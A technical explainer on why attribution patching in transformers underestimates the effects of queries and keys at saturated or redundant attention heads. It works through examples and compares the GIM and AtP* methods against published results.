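Hoffmann and colleagues found nearly the opposite of saturation. Most weights were very small, and the regions with the digits received low, almost uniform attention. When they divided the scores by 1/3 instead of 8, which makes attention much sharper, all ten runs succeeded after an average of 67 passes. Dividing by the scores' measured standard deviation whenever it was below the usual 8 reduced the average to 28. Enlarging the gradients also worked in all ten runs, but it failed in all four runs of a harder version in which the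 digits and garments changed places, while the measured standard deviation worked in three of four. Since sharper attention fixed the problem, these experiments are evidence about weights near 0 and don't show that heads dominated by one token hold back learning.

Very small weights are common in language models too. In the model where Duvvuri and Dhillon found most weights below 0.001, about 20% were below $10^{-7}$. Sequence length alone can't explain these values, because spreading attention evenly over the 1,024 tokens in each training sequence would give each token a weight about 10,000 times larger than $10^{-7}$. A token with a weight of $10^{-7}$ would receive half the attention only if its score rose by about 16.

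With two tokens and one-component values, the slope of ordinary attention's output with respect to the first score is $(v_1-v_2)\,a_1(1-a_1)$, which vanishes as $a_1$ approaches 0 or 1. LASER instead averages the exponentials of the values, weighted by attention, and takes the logarithm of the result. If $e^{v_1}$ is much larger than $e^{v_2}$, its slope is approximately $1-a_1$, which is large when $a_1$ is small but still vanishes as $a_1$ approaches 1. Zheng and colleagues multiply each weight by its score. The derivative of $z_ja_j$ with respect to $z_j$ is $a_j + z_ja_j(1-a_j)$, which does not vanish when $a_j$ is near 1. Both terms contain $a_j$, however, so the derivative remains small for most tokens with weights near 0.

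The gains from both changes are modest. In language models of up to 7.7 billion parameters, LASER improved average accuracy on downstream tasks by up to 1.44%. Zheng and colleagues mainly tested a normalized version of their method. With a common position encoding, it lowered perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 38.29 to 37.57 on books split into 512-token sequences. Both methods also change what the head computes in the forward pass, so the improvements can't be attributed to larger gradients alone.

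### How concentrated attention is in language models

How often this matters depends on how many rows (the attention weights of one query) a single token dominates. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* followed three models with 774 million parameters through early training. The average top weight rose from 0.010 to 0.174, but in every layer and at every checkpoint examined, at least half of the sampled rows kept a $\theta$ close to 1. Only a minority became dominated by one token and lost much of their sensitivity. Fully trained models may have many more such rows.

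In trained models, the first token often receives a large share of attention whatever its content, a pattern known as an attention sink. *Contribution Weights* (2026) measures concentration with entropy, which is 0 when one token has all the attention and $\log n$ when $n$ tokens share it equally. For a LLaMA model with 8 billion parameters, the average entropy is 1.21 with the first token included, equivalent to an even spread over about three tokens, and 2.61 without it, equivalent to about fourteen. Much of the apparent concentration therefore comes from the sink. The sink still counts like any other token in the Jacobian. If it receives 0.99 of the attention, every derivative in the row is at most 0.02, however evenly the other tokens share the rest.

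Saturation also depends on the text. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) counted attention rows with a top weight above 0.95 in two language models. They compared passages that a model can continue word for word from its training data with an equal number that it can't. Such rows were 1.40 times as frequent on the memorized passages in Pythia-2.8B and 1.76 times as frequent in GPT-2-XL. The two sets were not matched for how predictable the text was, so memorization itself may not be the cause. Either way, a gradient method can work for a head on one prompt and fail for the same head on another. The study doesn't report the total number of rows, so its counts don't show what share of attention in these models is saturated.

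## Why attribution patching misses queries and keys at saturated heads

In the two-key example, the slope of the sigmoid at the clean input is about 0.0000454, so attribution patching estimates the effect of patching the query as −20 × 0.0000454, or −0.0009. The true effect, −0.9999, is about 1,100 times as large. A ranking by estimated effect would put this query near the bottom.

### Why the estimate is so small

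Attribution patching takes its gradient only at the clean input. For a query or a key, this gradient passes through the softmax Jacobian, which is close to zero when one token receives nearly all the attention. If the patch changes the scores enough to shift attention to other tokens, and the metric depends on which tokens receive it, the effect is large but the estimate is still close to zero.

The formulas for the Jacobian give the size of the error. Suppose that patching a query changes its scores by $c_1, \dots, c_n$, and let $g_j$ again be the gradient of the metric with respect to weight $j$. Multiplying each score gradient by the matching score change and adding up gives the estimate

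$$\hat I = \sum_j a_j (g_j - \bar g)\, c_j = \mathrm{Cov}_a(g, c).$$

If the top token has weight $1-\varepsilon$, all the other tokens together have probability $\varepsilon$. The variance of $c$ is then at most $\varepsilon R_c^2$, where $R_c$ is the difference between the largest and the smallest score change. The same holds for $g$, with $R_g$ defined in the same way. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so

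$$|\hat I| \le \varepsilon\, R_c\, R_g.$$

If everything after the softmax is linear, a patch that moves all the attention can change the metric by as much as $R_g$. The estimate can reach that size only if $R_c$ is at least $1/\varepsilon$. But the top token's attention falls to half once its score drops by about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ relative to the others. In the two-key example, $1/\varepsilon$ is about 22,000 and $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ is about 10, so a patch that changes the score gap by 10 or 20 can redirect the head's attention even though its estimate is negligible.

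The error is much smaller when attention is only moderately concentrated. If a patch lowers the top token's score just enough to leave it with half the attention, the linear prediction underestimates the lost weight by a factor of about 3 if the top weight was originally 0.95, 11 if it was 0.99, and 72 if it was 0.999. Estimates may therefore still be usable for heads just above 0.95, the threshold Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro used for their counts.

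In all these cases, the metric can be very sensitive to the attention weights. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that the gradient can be large with respect to a weight but near zero with respect to the score, because it shrinks when backpropagated through the softmax. In the two-key example, the derivative of the metric is 1 with respect to the first weight and 0.0000454 with respect to the score gap.

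### When a small estimate is right

Saturation on the clean input doesn't make an estimate wrong by itself. In the failure Kramár and colleagues describe, the clean input is in a flat region of the softmax and the corrupted input is outside it. If the patch widens the score gap from 10 to 15, the metric rises by only 0.00005. The estimate is 0.0002, five times too large, but both numbers are negligible. Narrowing the gap from 10 to 5 has a true effect of −0.0066 and an estimated effect of −0.0002. The relative error is large, but the component is still unimportant.

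Closely matched prompts probably make such harmless cases common. The Barcelona and Beijing prompts differ in a single input token. Every activation before that token is identical in the two runs, since later tokens can't influence earlier ones, so patching it has no effect and the estimate is correctly zero. After that token, a head that attends to city names is likely to attend to the same position on both prompts. In an experiment with larger patches, Tanyel and Ayvaz copied a token's whole state from one run into another and found that 90% of the effect remained when they held the attention weights fixed. Most of the effect therefore bypassed the score path, but this result doesn't establish the effect of patching queries and keys separately.

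A key's gradient is a sum over queries, some of which may spread their attention, so the estimate loses only the contributions that pass through saturated queries. If a key matters only to one saturated query, such as the query at the last position, no other contributions make up for the loss.

Values and head outputs don't pass through their own head's softmax, but they can feed the queries and keys of later heads. If an early component matters because it changes where a later, saturated head attends, its gradient has to pass through that head's softmax. Nanda therefore expected attribution patching to do badly on any circuit with a few crucial attention weights that start very close to 0 or 1, whichever component the experimenter patches.

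Estimates can also vanish because of the metric. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, warn against using the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output distribution is from the clean run's. It is never negative and equals zero on the clean run, so the clean run is a minimum and every gradient there is zero. The log probability of a token has a milder version of this problem. When the model is already almost certain of the token, the gradient is small, which shrinks all estimates by roughly the same factor and largely preserves their order. A saturated head distorts the ranking more because it shrinks the estimates for only some components.

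### The same two inputs in the opposite direction

Exchanging the start and end of a patch reverses the sign of the true effect in the two-key example and leaves its size unchanged. The estimate can change by a factor of thousands:

| Score gap before the patch | Score gap after the patch | Estimate | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10 | −0.0009 | −0.9999 |
| −10 | 10 | 0.0009 | 0.9999 |
| 10 | 0 | −0.0005 | −0.50 |
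| 0 | 10 | 2.5 | 0.50 |

At a starting gap of 10, the slope is nearly zero, so the estimate misses an effect of one half. At a starting gap of 0, the slope is at its maximum of 0.25. Extending that slope over a distance of 10 gives an estimate of 2.5, which is impossible for a metric that always lies between 0 and 1, because the sigmoid levels off well before then. Swapping the start and end points doesn't help when the sigmoid is flat at both, as in the first two rows.

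For a patch that changes only one token's score, by an amount $t$, the error has an exact formula with any number of tokens. The other tokens keep their relative shares of the remaining attention, so the linear prediction is off by the same factor for the token's weight and for the head's output. If the token starts with weight $a$,

$$\frac{\text{true change}}{\text{linear prediction}} = \frac{e^t - 1}{t\,(1 - a + a e^t)}.$$

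The ratio of the true change in attention weight to the linear prediction approaches 1 as $t$ goes to zero. When $a$ is 0.999, lowering the score by 7 gives a ratio of about 75, so the prediction is far too small. When $a$ is 0.5, the same change gives a ratio of about 0.29, so the prediction is about three and a half times too large. The error is small for moderate shifts. Nanda expected the method to work when a weight goes from 0.3 to 0.7, and the linear prediction for that change is 0.36 instead of 0.40.

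In a real model, taking the gradient at whichever input is less saturated changes more than the slope of one head. A gradient at the corrupted input is computed with every other activation corrupted too, so it estimates whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour rather than whether it is necessary. Kramár and colleagues found that AtP\* ranked components notably worse with gradients taken at the corrupted input, on prompts where Pythia-12B, an open language model with 12 billion parameters, has to work out which of two people receives an object. They had no satisfactory explanation. A flat softmax directly after the patched query or key can't be the reason, because AtP\* recomputes that softmax.

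### False negatives in Pythia-12B

The main evidence that saturation causes false negatives in practice comes from the same model. Kramár and colleagues used the Barcelona and Beijing prompts to measure the true effect of each query, key, value and head output at each position. They then compared each component's rank by true effect with its rank by attribution patching. Many components with large effects ranked much lower by attribution patching, and the largest drops were especially common among queries and keys.

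For each query and key, the plot also shows the largest change the patch caused in any attention weight. Many of the false negatives had large changes, which Kramár and colleagues take as a sign of saturation. This evidence is limited because a query or key can affect the output only by changing attention weights, so we should also expect large changes among the important components that attribution patching ranked correctly. A large change also doesn't show where the weight started. It could have fallen from nearly 1, or risen from nearly 0 at a head that spread its attention widely.

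In a more convincing comparison from the same figure, Kramár and colleagues recomputed the softmax exactly for each patched query or key and kept the rest of the estimate linear. Many of the false negatives disappeared. Since only the treatment of the softmax differed, its linear approximation must have caused those errors.

A plot for one prompt pair can show that the failure occurs in a model of this size, but not how often. Kramár and colleagues chose this pair because they expected it to involve a fairly clean circuit, and they used single-token place names that a much smaller Pythia model already predicted well. They compared only ranks, which can exaggerate errors, because a tiny difference can move a component down thousands of places when thousands of components have almost equal estimates. They also didn't measure how common false positives were. Plain attribution patching still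 found the most important components with less compute than any of the gradient-free methods they tested, so it remains useful despite its false negatives.

Nanda's good results for queries and keys in GPT-2 Small are compatible with these failures. He used a smaller model and a different task, and patched in the opposite direction. His patches may have mostly caused moderate shifts in attention, but nobody seems to have checked this.

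### How accurate the estimates are overall

Other comparisons with activation patching measure the error from all causes combined. In an early one, Syed and colleagues scored edges, the connections from one component's output to another's input, in a small model that completes Python documentation. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects, and the line of best fit had a slope of 0.531. They concluded that attribution patching overestimates effects by a factor of about two.

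The slope doesn't support that conclusion very well. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations. An $R^2$ of 0.27 means a correlation of about 0.52, so the ratio is about 1.02. The estimates and the true effects therefore have almost the same spread, and the slope is near one half mainly because their correlation is low.

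Syed and colleagues also took an edge with an unusually large estimate and moved its activation gradually from the clean value to the corrupted one. The metric followed a concave curve, so its slope kept decreasing and the initial slope overstated the total change. Saturation on the clean input typically has the opposite effect, making estimates too small. Their other examples of concave curves all involve edges from the embeddings, and they suspect that a weighted average of two embeddings is an abnormal input for the model. These results are therefore not evidence of saturated attention. They do show that estimates can rank edges usefully even when their values are inaccurate. On two of three tasks, keeping the edges with the largest estimates recovered known circuits better than ACDC, a slower search that uses activation patching.

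Later work found that the accuracy of attribution patching varies widely. *When Attribution Patching Lies* measured the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of the true effects. Across 14 combinations of model and task, this error ranged from 7% to 69%. It was 15% to 22% when the model had to identify which person receives an object, and 42% to 69% when it had to recall a fact. The corrupted prompts swapped names in the first task and contained a random token in the second, so the task alone may not explain the difference. The paper attributes most of the error to how later layers respond.

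The contrast is even greater in robot-control models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* compared whole-layer estimates with activation patching results and found a correlation of 0.946 in GR00T N1.7, but 0.089 in π0.5, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

In GPT-2 Small, *RelP* (2025) confirmed Nanda's finding that attribution patching is less reliable in the residual stream and at the first MLP layer. Nanda mostly blamed the residual stream errors on the normalization before each layer, but *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) found about the same errors in GPT-2 Small and in a version fine-tuned to work without normalization. These errors can't be assigned to the softmax either, because large patches to the residual stream change queries, keys, values and MLP inputs all at once.

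### Why false negatives cost more than false positives

Kramár and colleagues measure a method's efficiency by how many forward passes it takes to find and confirm the $K$ components with the largest true effects. The experimenter patches components in descending order of estimated effect. The search isn't complete until it reaches whichever of those $K$ components has the lowest estimate, so a single false negative can determine how many passes the search takes.

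*When Attribution Patching Lies* gives a small example from GPT-2 in which attribution patching underestimated one attention head's effect by a factor of 4.4. The head had the seventh-largest true effect but was ranked 27th, so checking only the top 20 heads would have missed it. Patching all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small is easy, but in a larger model, reaching a component ranked one millionth would take a million forward passes. The experimenter would also have no reason to search that far, because nothing in the ranking would indicate that an important component had been placed too low.

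False positives do matter when the number of checks is limited. An effect of 0.5 that is estimated at 2.5 ranks near the top of the list, and enough such overestimates can push a correctly estimated component below the cutoff. They matter even more if nobody verifies the candidates, because a method that keeps the highest-scoring edges also keeps the overestimated ones. Syed and colleagues got better circuits when they ran ACDC on the edges that remained after pruning, but ACDC can't restore an edge that the pruning already removed.

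Averaging over more prompts may not solve the problem. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* found that the same components tend to have similar errors on different prompts for one task. A head that saturates on every prompt of a task would produce such errors. In the paper's GPT-2 illustration, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. The paper also notes that a large estimate doesn't imply a large error, so if we check the components with the largest estimates, many will be ones that the gradient had already estimated well.

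To look for missed components, Kramár and colleagues propose patching random subsets of the components outside the top candidates. For each component, they compare the average effect of subsets that include it with the average effect of subsets that don't. A statistical test then gives an upper bound, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest effect still missing. The procedure runs the model with the patches in place, so a flat softmax doesn't cause it to miss a component. It assumes that the effects of components patched together roughly add up, which may not hold for a query and a key of the same head. In one test with 1,024 top candidates, the bound reflected the largest false negative fairly early in the sampling.

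## Zero gradients when the attended tokens carry the same information

The gradient with respect to a score, $a_j(g_j - \bar g)$, is zero whenever $g_j$ equals the weighted average $\bar g$. Under saturation, the two are nearly equal for the token with almost all the attention, because that token almost entirely determines the average. They are also equal when several tokens share the attention and extra attention to any of them would change the metric by the same amount.

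*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin et al.) gives an example with attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0. If the metric is the head's output, the $g_j$ are 1, 1 and 0, and their weighted average is 1. The score gradients of the first two tokens are $0.5 \times (1-1) = 0$, and the third is zero because its weight is zero. This attention is not saturated, since the derivative of the first weight with respect to its own score is 0.25, the largest possible value. Raising that score moves attention from the second token to the first, but the output doesn't change because both tokens have the same value.

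### How the gradients cancel

Rewriting the score gradient as a sum over pairs of tokens makes the cancellation visible:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_j} = a_j \sum_{k \neq j} a_k\,(g_j - g_k).$$

A pair contributes little if either token receives little attention, or if the two have similar $g$. Edin and colleagues turn this into a bound. They call a token significant if its weight exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$, and prove that if all significant tokens have the same $g$, the gradient for each of them satisfies

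$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_j}\right| \le \varepsilon\, a_j \sum_{k:\, a_k \le \varepsilon} |g_j - g_k|.$$

The attention-score gradients can be zero even when the attended tokens have different value vectors. Since $g_j = r \cdot v_j$, differences perpendicular to the gradient $r$ don't change $g_j$.

An exact formula shows how this relates to saturation. Suppose a group of tokens has combined weight $P$ and a common $g_S$, and let $g_R$ be the attention-weighted average of $g$ over the remaining tokens. Then $\bar g = P g_S + (1-P)g_R$, so for every token in the group,

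$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_j} = a_j\,(1-P)\,(g_S - g_R).$$

The gradient goes to zero as the group's total attention $P$ approaches 1, no matter how that attention is divided among its tokens. A saturated head is the special case of a group with one token. If the group has only 60% of the attention, the factor $1-P$ is 0.4 and the gradient does not vanish.

### Patching one score at a time

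A softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero. With scores of 5, 5 and 0 and the same values of 1, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.498, 0.498 and 0.003, and the output is 0.9966. Lowering the first score by 10 reduces the output by only 0.003, because nearly all of the lost attention shifts to the second token. Lowering only the second score has the same effect. Lowering both by 10 reduces the output by 0.983.

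Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. Researchers had already used "self-repair" for cases where other components compensate for one that an experimenter has ablated (removed or overwritten). Here, the softmax itself compensates. The head behaves like an OR gate, since either of the first two tokens is enough to produce the output.

At a saturated head, activation patching reveals an effect that the gradient does not. With self-repair, patching one token's key also has little effect, so activation patching doesn't reveal it either. A small estimate from attribution patching then doesn't count as a false negative by the usual standard, and checking it with an extra forward pass would only confirm it.

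Patching a query is different because it changes all of that query's scores at once. Suppose the keys are 1, 1 and 0 and the patch changes the query from 5 to −5. Both high scores fall by 10, so the true effect is −0.983. Attribution patching estimates −0.033, about 29 times too small. Self-repair can therefore cause ordinary false negatives for queries even though no single token dominates. The same can happen with an earlier component that feeds both keys.

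### How GIM changes the backward pass

Edin and colleagues propose Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) to estimate what happens when several interacting quantities change together. GIM changes three rules in the backward pass and leaves the forward pass unchanged.

The first change concerns the softmax. GIM divides the scores by a temperature $T$ greater than 1 and recomputes the attention weights:

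$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}.$$

It then uses these flatter weights in the score gradient, which becomes $p_j\big(g_j - \sum_k p_k g_k\big)$. Edin and colleagues set $T = 2$, which takes the square root of every weight and rescales the results to sum to 1. Tokens with little attention get more weight, and their $g$ is less likely to match that of the strongly attended tokens, so the differences no longer cancel. With scores of 5, 5 and 0, the weights become 0.480, 0.480 and 0.039. The gradient for each of the first two scores rises from about 0.0017 to about 0.019.

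The true derivative of a softmax at temperature $T$ also contains a factor of $1/T$. The paper mentions this factor, but neither it nor the documentation of the accompanying Python package, PyPI's *GIM*, specifies whether GIM applies it. With the factor, the gradient in the example would be 0.0095 instead of 0.019, still more than five times the original. The factor could also affect rankings, since it would shrink the gradient through the score path but not the value path.

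A higher temperature also helps at saturated heads. In the two-key example, it raises the slope at a gap of 10 from 0.0000454 to 0.0066. The estimated effect of patching the query then grows from −0.0009 to −0.13, or to −0.07 if the factor of $1/T$ is included. This is still much too small, but the query would no longer rank near the bottom.

However, the temperature doesn't depend on how far the patch moves the scores, and it can flatten attention too much. If one token's score is 10 higher than each of 999 others, its weight is 0.957 in the forward pass but only 0.13 at temperature 2. The gradient then depends mostly on tokens that received almost no attention in the forward pass.

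GIM's second change is to the normalization before each layer, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its spread. Removing one component's contribution usually reduces the spread, so the normalization amplifies everything that remains, which is another form of self-repair. GIM treats the divisor as a constant in the backward pass, which removes this compensation from the gradient.

GIM's third change is to halve the gradient at the product of queries and keys, at the product of attention weights and values, and at a similar product inside many MLP layers. To see why, suppose a query is $4x$ and a key is $5x$. Their product is $20x^2$, which equals 180 at $x = 3$ and has a slope of 120 there. The linear estimate of the drop from setting $x$ to 0 is $3 \times 120 = 360$, twice the true drop, because it counts the effect through the query and the effect through the key in full. The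 default settings in the PyPI documentation match this change. They multiply value gradients by 0.5 and query and key gradients, which pass through two products, by 0.25.

Halving gives the exact answer in this example because both factors depend on $x$ and $x$ goes all the way to 0. If $x$ goes to 1 instead, the true drop is 160, but the halved estimate is 120. If a patch replaces only the query, the ordinary gradient of the product is exact, and halving it makes the estimate too small. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that dividing by 2 is too coarse when a component contributes more to the query than to the key, or the reverse.

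### Joint ablation in language models

To test whether self-repair occurs in real models, Edin and colleagues searched for heads that approximately satisfy the condition in their bound. They ranked attention weights by $g_j a_j$, kept the top 1%, and required at least two tokens with weights above 0.01. They counted a case as self-repair if the standard deviation of $g$ across those tokens was less than a tenth of the mean. Every input contained such cases, and the average number ranged from 65 to 1,200 depending on the model and dataset.

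They then ablated the two largest scores in each case, first separately and then together. In Llama-3.2 1B, on the fact-checking dataset FEVER, the joint effect was consistently larger than the sum of the two separate effects. Gradients with the higher temperature came closer to the joint effect than ordinary gradients did. Other models and datasets gave similar results, as did tests with three scores.

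These experiments are good evidence that self-repair happens where the formula predicts it. They are weaker evidence of how common it is, because the counts depend on thresholds that Edin and colleagues say serve only to produce a countable set of cases. Some of the improvement from the higher temperature is also to be expected, because they selected the technique for how well it approximated joint ablation.

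### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Edin and colleagues also used GIM to rank the tokens of a prompt by importance, and tested the rankings with two measures. Comprehensiveness is how much removing the highest-ranked tokens lowers the model's output, so higher is better. Sufficiency is how much removing all the other tokens lowers the output, so lower is better.

The test covered seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and six datasets for question answering, fact-checking, sentiment and hate speech. GIM was best or tied for best on comprehensiveness in 29 of the 42 combinations of model and dataset, and on sufficiency in 36, based on the published scores, which have two decimals.

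GIM's lead depends heavily on which method it is compared with. On the question-answering dataset BoolQ with Llama-3.2 1B, comprehensiveness was 0.18 for the gradient multiplied by the input, 0.66 for AttnLRP (a method that propagates relevance backwards through the network), and 0.69 for GIM. Averaged over the 30 of 42 combinations for which AttnLRP was available, GIM's comprehensiveness was only 0.005 higher than AttnLRP's, and its sufficiency was 0.03 better.

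Most of GIM's improvement over ordinary gradients doesn't come from the softmax. Edin and colleagues removed each of the three changes in turn, using five of the models and all six datasets. Averaging their published scores gives these differences from the full method:

| Change removed from GIM | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Halving at products | −0.30 | +0.31 |
| Constant normalization | −0.12 | +0.27 |
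| Higher softmax temperature | −0.01 | +0.03 |

Removing any of GIM's three components makes the average scores worse, but removing the higher temperature matters least by far. The exact temperature also often makes little difference. On BoolQ with Gemma-2 2B, comprehensiveness was 0.53 at temperature 1, 0.59 at 2 and 0.61 at 100, where the weights in the backward pass are almost uniform. In other cases, high temperatures made the scores worse. On FEVER with Qwen-2.5 1.5B, sufficiency worsened from 0.25 at temperature 1 to 0.31 at 2 and 0.47 at 100. GIM's good overall scores are therefore only weak evidence that attention self-repair was a major problem for the other methods.

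### Results for circuits

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark tests circuits, which are small sets of edges that should account for a behaviour on their own. One of its scores measures the circuit's performance relative to the full model across a range of circuit sizes. GIM averaged 2.13 on this score, compared with 0.93 for edge attribution patching and 1.56 for the best competing method with results on every task.

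Edin and colleagues also list results for exact activation patching of every edge in three of the test settings, where it scored 2.30, 1.21 and 0.85, while GIM scored 2.24, 2.02 and 2.47. GIM's lead in the last two settings is larger than we would expect if it were only a good approximation of single-edge effects. Building a circuit means removing many edges together, so effects measured one edge at a time can be a poor guide even when they are exact.

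The size of these scores needs careful interpretation, though, because an average above 1 means that the circuits outperform the full model. This can happen when a method leaves out edges that hurt performance. On the benchmark's other score, which measures how far a circuit's performance is from the full model's, GIM did about as well as a method based on integrated gradients.

### Errors for individual heads

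*When Attribution Patching Lies* compared GIM with activation patching of one component at a time and got much worse results. GIM had significantly higher error than plain attribution patching on the five components with the largest true effects in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. When GPT-2 had to identify which person receives an object, the error was 18% for attribution patching and 55% for GIM. On a number-comparison task with Llama-3.1 8B, the errors were close, at 19.5% for attribution patching and 21.2% for GIM. The exception was GPT-2 on the number-comparison task, where GIM reduced the error from 44.1% to 41.4% but still did worse at identifying the most important heads.

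The paper attributes this to GIM being designed to find faithful circuits of edges rather than to measure the effects of single components accurately. That explanation fits how GIM works. When an experimenter patches one head, later softmaxes and normalizations compensate, and the measured effect includes their compensation. GIM is designed to remove some of this compensation from the gradient.

Scale probably contributes too. The comparison measures how far each estimate is from the true effect, so a method that repeatedly halves gradients can score badly even if it ranks the components correctly. For the query patch with scores of 5, 5 and 0, the higher temperature moves the estimate from −0.033 to −0.38, closer to the true effect of −0.983, but GIM's factor of 0.25 shrinks it to −0.095. Scale doesn't explain the worse identification of heads in GPT-2, however.

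### Whether a redundant component is important

Edin and colleagues motivate GIM with an analogy from the causality researcher Judea Pearl. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner, and either shot alone would be fatal. Stopping one soldier doesn't save the prisoner, so testing one soldier at a time would suggest that neither is responsible. Their responsibility becomes clear only when both are stopped.

The analogy is convincing if the aim is to list everything that a head used to produce its output. A list that omits both tokens in the OR-gate example would leave the output unexplained. But someone who wants to predict the result of editing one key needs the individual effect, which is almost zero. Edin and colleagues agree that the joint effect is appropriate when an intervention would change several interacting scores, and the individual effect otherwise. GIM always treats all the interacting scores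 as changing, a simplification they call naive, because it is very hard to trace which scores an early component affects in a deep model.

For a simple redundancy like this one, another solution is activation patching in the opposite direction, which tests whether a component is sufficient. If both scores start at −5, the output is 0.013, and restoring only the first score to 5 raises it to 0.993. Restoring only the second does the same, so this test finds both tokens. The gradient at the starting point still predicts an increase of only 0.07, because both weights are close to zero there.

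Joint effects also don't determine how much credit each component should get. Dividing the joint effect equally in the example gives each token −0.49. If ten tokens carried the same information, each would get about −0.1, even though removing any nine of them would barely change the output. Measuring joint effects directly avoids GIM's approximations, but a query that attends to 1,000 tokens has 499,500 pairs of scores to test. Testing only pairs would also miss redundancy among three or more tokens.

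## Recomputing the softmax for patched queries and keys

Attribution patching uses a linear approximation for everything between a component and the metric. For a query or key at a saturated head, this approximation is worst at the head's own softmax, which takes little compute to evaluate exactly. The query-key fix, proposed by Kramár and colleagues, therefore recomputes the attention weights that a patch would produce and uses the gradient only for what follows. Their improved version of attribution patching, AtP\*, combines this fix with GradDrop, which addresses an unrelated failure.

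### Patched queries

The fix needs the same passes as attribution patching. We keep the queries from the corrupted run, the keys and attention weights from the clean run, and the gradient $g_j$ of the metric with respect to each attention weight. For each query, we then take the dot products of its corrupted version with the clean keys, apply the softmax to get new weights $a'_j$, and compute

$$\hat I_{\text{fix}} = \sum_j (a'_j - a_j)\, g_j.$$

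In the two-key example, the patch changes the weights from 0.99995 and 0.00005 to 0.00005 and 0.99995. The gradients with respect to the weights are 1 and 0, so the estimate is −0.9999, which equals the true effect. Plain attribution patching gives −0.0009.

The fix is exact here because everything after the softmax is linear. In general, $g_j = r \cdot v_j$, and patching a query doesn't change the values, so the sum equals $r \cdot \Delta o$, where $\Delta o$ is the exact change in the head's weighted sum of values. Any remaining error therefore comes from later layers.

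The sum equals the average of $g$ under the new weights minus its average under the old ones. It can't exceed the range of $g$, however far the scores move, so the fix also removes the overestimates that the softmax causes. For a patch that moves the gap from 0 to 10, the estimate falls from 2.5 to the correct 0.50. The fix also works when a query splits its attention between two tokens with the same value. For the query patch with initial scores of 5, 5 and 0, it gives the true −0.983, whereas attribution patching gave −0.033.

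### Patched keys

A key affects the query at its own position and every later one, so the estimate for a key adds up the contributions from all of them:

$$\hat I_{\text{fix}}(k_t) = \sum_{i \ge t} \sum_{j \le i} \big(a^{(t)}_{ij} - a_{ij}\big)\, g_{ij},$$

where $a^{(t)}_{ij}$ is the weight that query $i$ gives token $j$ after we replace key $t$ alone. Computing this directly is expensive. A prompt of 1,024 tokens has 524,800 pairs of a key and a query that can attend to it, and recomputing the whole softmax for each pair produces about 358 million weights per head. The cost grows with the cube of the prompt length $T$, while ordinary attention grows only with its square.

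Kramár and colleagues avoid the extra factor of $T$ by using the fact that replacing one key changes only one score per query. Take a single query, drop its index, and let $\Delta z_t$ be the change in the score of token $t$. The token's log odds rise by the same amount, which gives its new weight $a'_t$ directly. The other tokens keep their relative shares of the rest, so each of their weights is multiplied by $(1-a'_t)/(1-a_t)$, and the sum over all tokens collapses to

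$$\sum_j (a'_j - a_j)\,g_j = \frac{a'_t - a_t}{1-a_t}\,(g_t - \bar g).$$

The average $\bar g$ is the same for every key, so we compute it once per query. Each query-key pair then takes a fixed number of operations, so the total grows with $T^2$. We compute the score changes by multiplying the clean queries by the corrupted keys, which takes as many dot products as ordinary attention.

We can check the formula on the three-token example, with weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 and values of 1, 3 and 0. If patching the first key lowers its score by 5, its weight falls to 0.013. The fraction in the formula is then $-0.652/0.335 = -1.95$, and multiplying it by $1 - 1.399$ gives an increase of 0.78 in the output. Recomputing all three weights gives the same number. The ordinary gradient gives an estimate of 1.33, which is more than the 0.79 increase from removing the token altogether.

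At a saturated head, the formula multiplies a very large number by a very small one. In the two-key example, patching the first key from 1 to −1 while keeping the query at 10 again lowers the key's score from 10 to −10. The difference $g_t - \bar g$ is only 0.0000454, which is why the gradient vanished, but the fraction in front of it is about −22,000, so their product is −0.9999.

With a score gap of 20, the second token's weight is about $2 \times 10^{-9}$, so 32-bit arithmetic rounds the first token's weight to exactly 1 and the denominator becomes zero. The published algorithm avoids this by working with logarithms and computing the log odds of the highest-scoring token directly from the scores.

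Applying the fix to all queries and keys takes less compute in total than two forward passes, because it repeats the attention calculation once for the queries and once for the keys but skips the MLP layers.

### Nonlinearities after the head

Suppose later layers turn the head's output $o$ into a probability, $\text{sigmoid}(10o - 5)$, which is the metric. Patching the query lowers it from 0.993 to 0.007, so the true effect is −0.987. The fix still gets the change in $o$ right, but it multiplies this change by the metric's slope at the clean input, which is 0.067. The resulting estimate is −0.067, about 15 times too small. Plain attribution patching gives −0.00006, about 16,000 times too small.

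The remaining error can also overstate the effect. If the metric is $o^2$, its slope at the clean input is about 2, so the fix gives an estimate of −2 when the true effect is −1.

If the downstream curve is steeper, the fix fails in the same way that attribution patching did with a single head. Suppose the head's output $o$ feeds the query of a second head, which also has two keys, with a score gap of $20o - 10$. On the clean input, the second head is as saturated as the first. Patching the first head's query reverses the attention of both heads and changes the metric by −0.9999. The fix estimates a change of only −0.0009, because it recomputes the first softmax but linearizes the second.

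The fix doesn't change the estimates for components other than queries and keys. If we patch the output of the first head instead of its query, the estimate comes from the ordinary gradient through the second softmax and is again −0.0009. The same applies to an early neuron that matters because it changes where a later head attends. AtP\* may find the later head's query or key but still miss the neuron.

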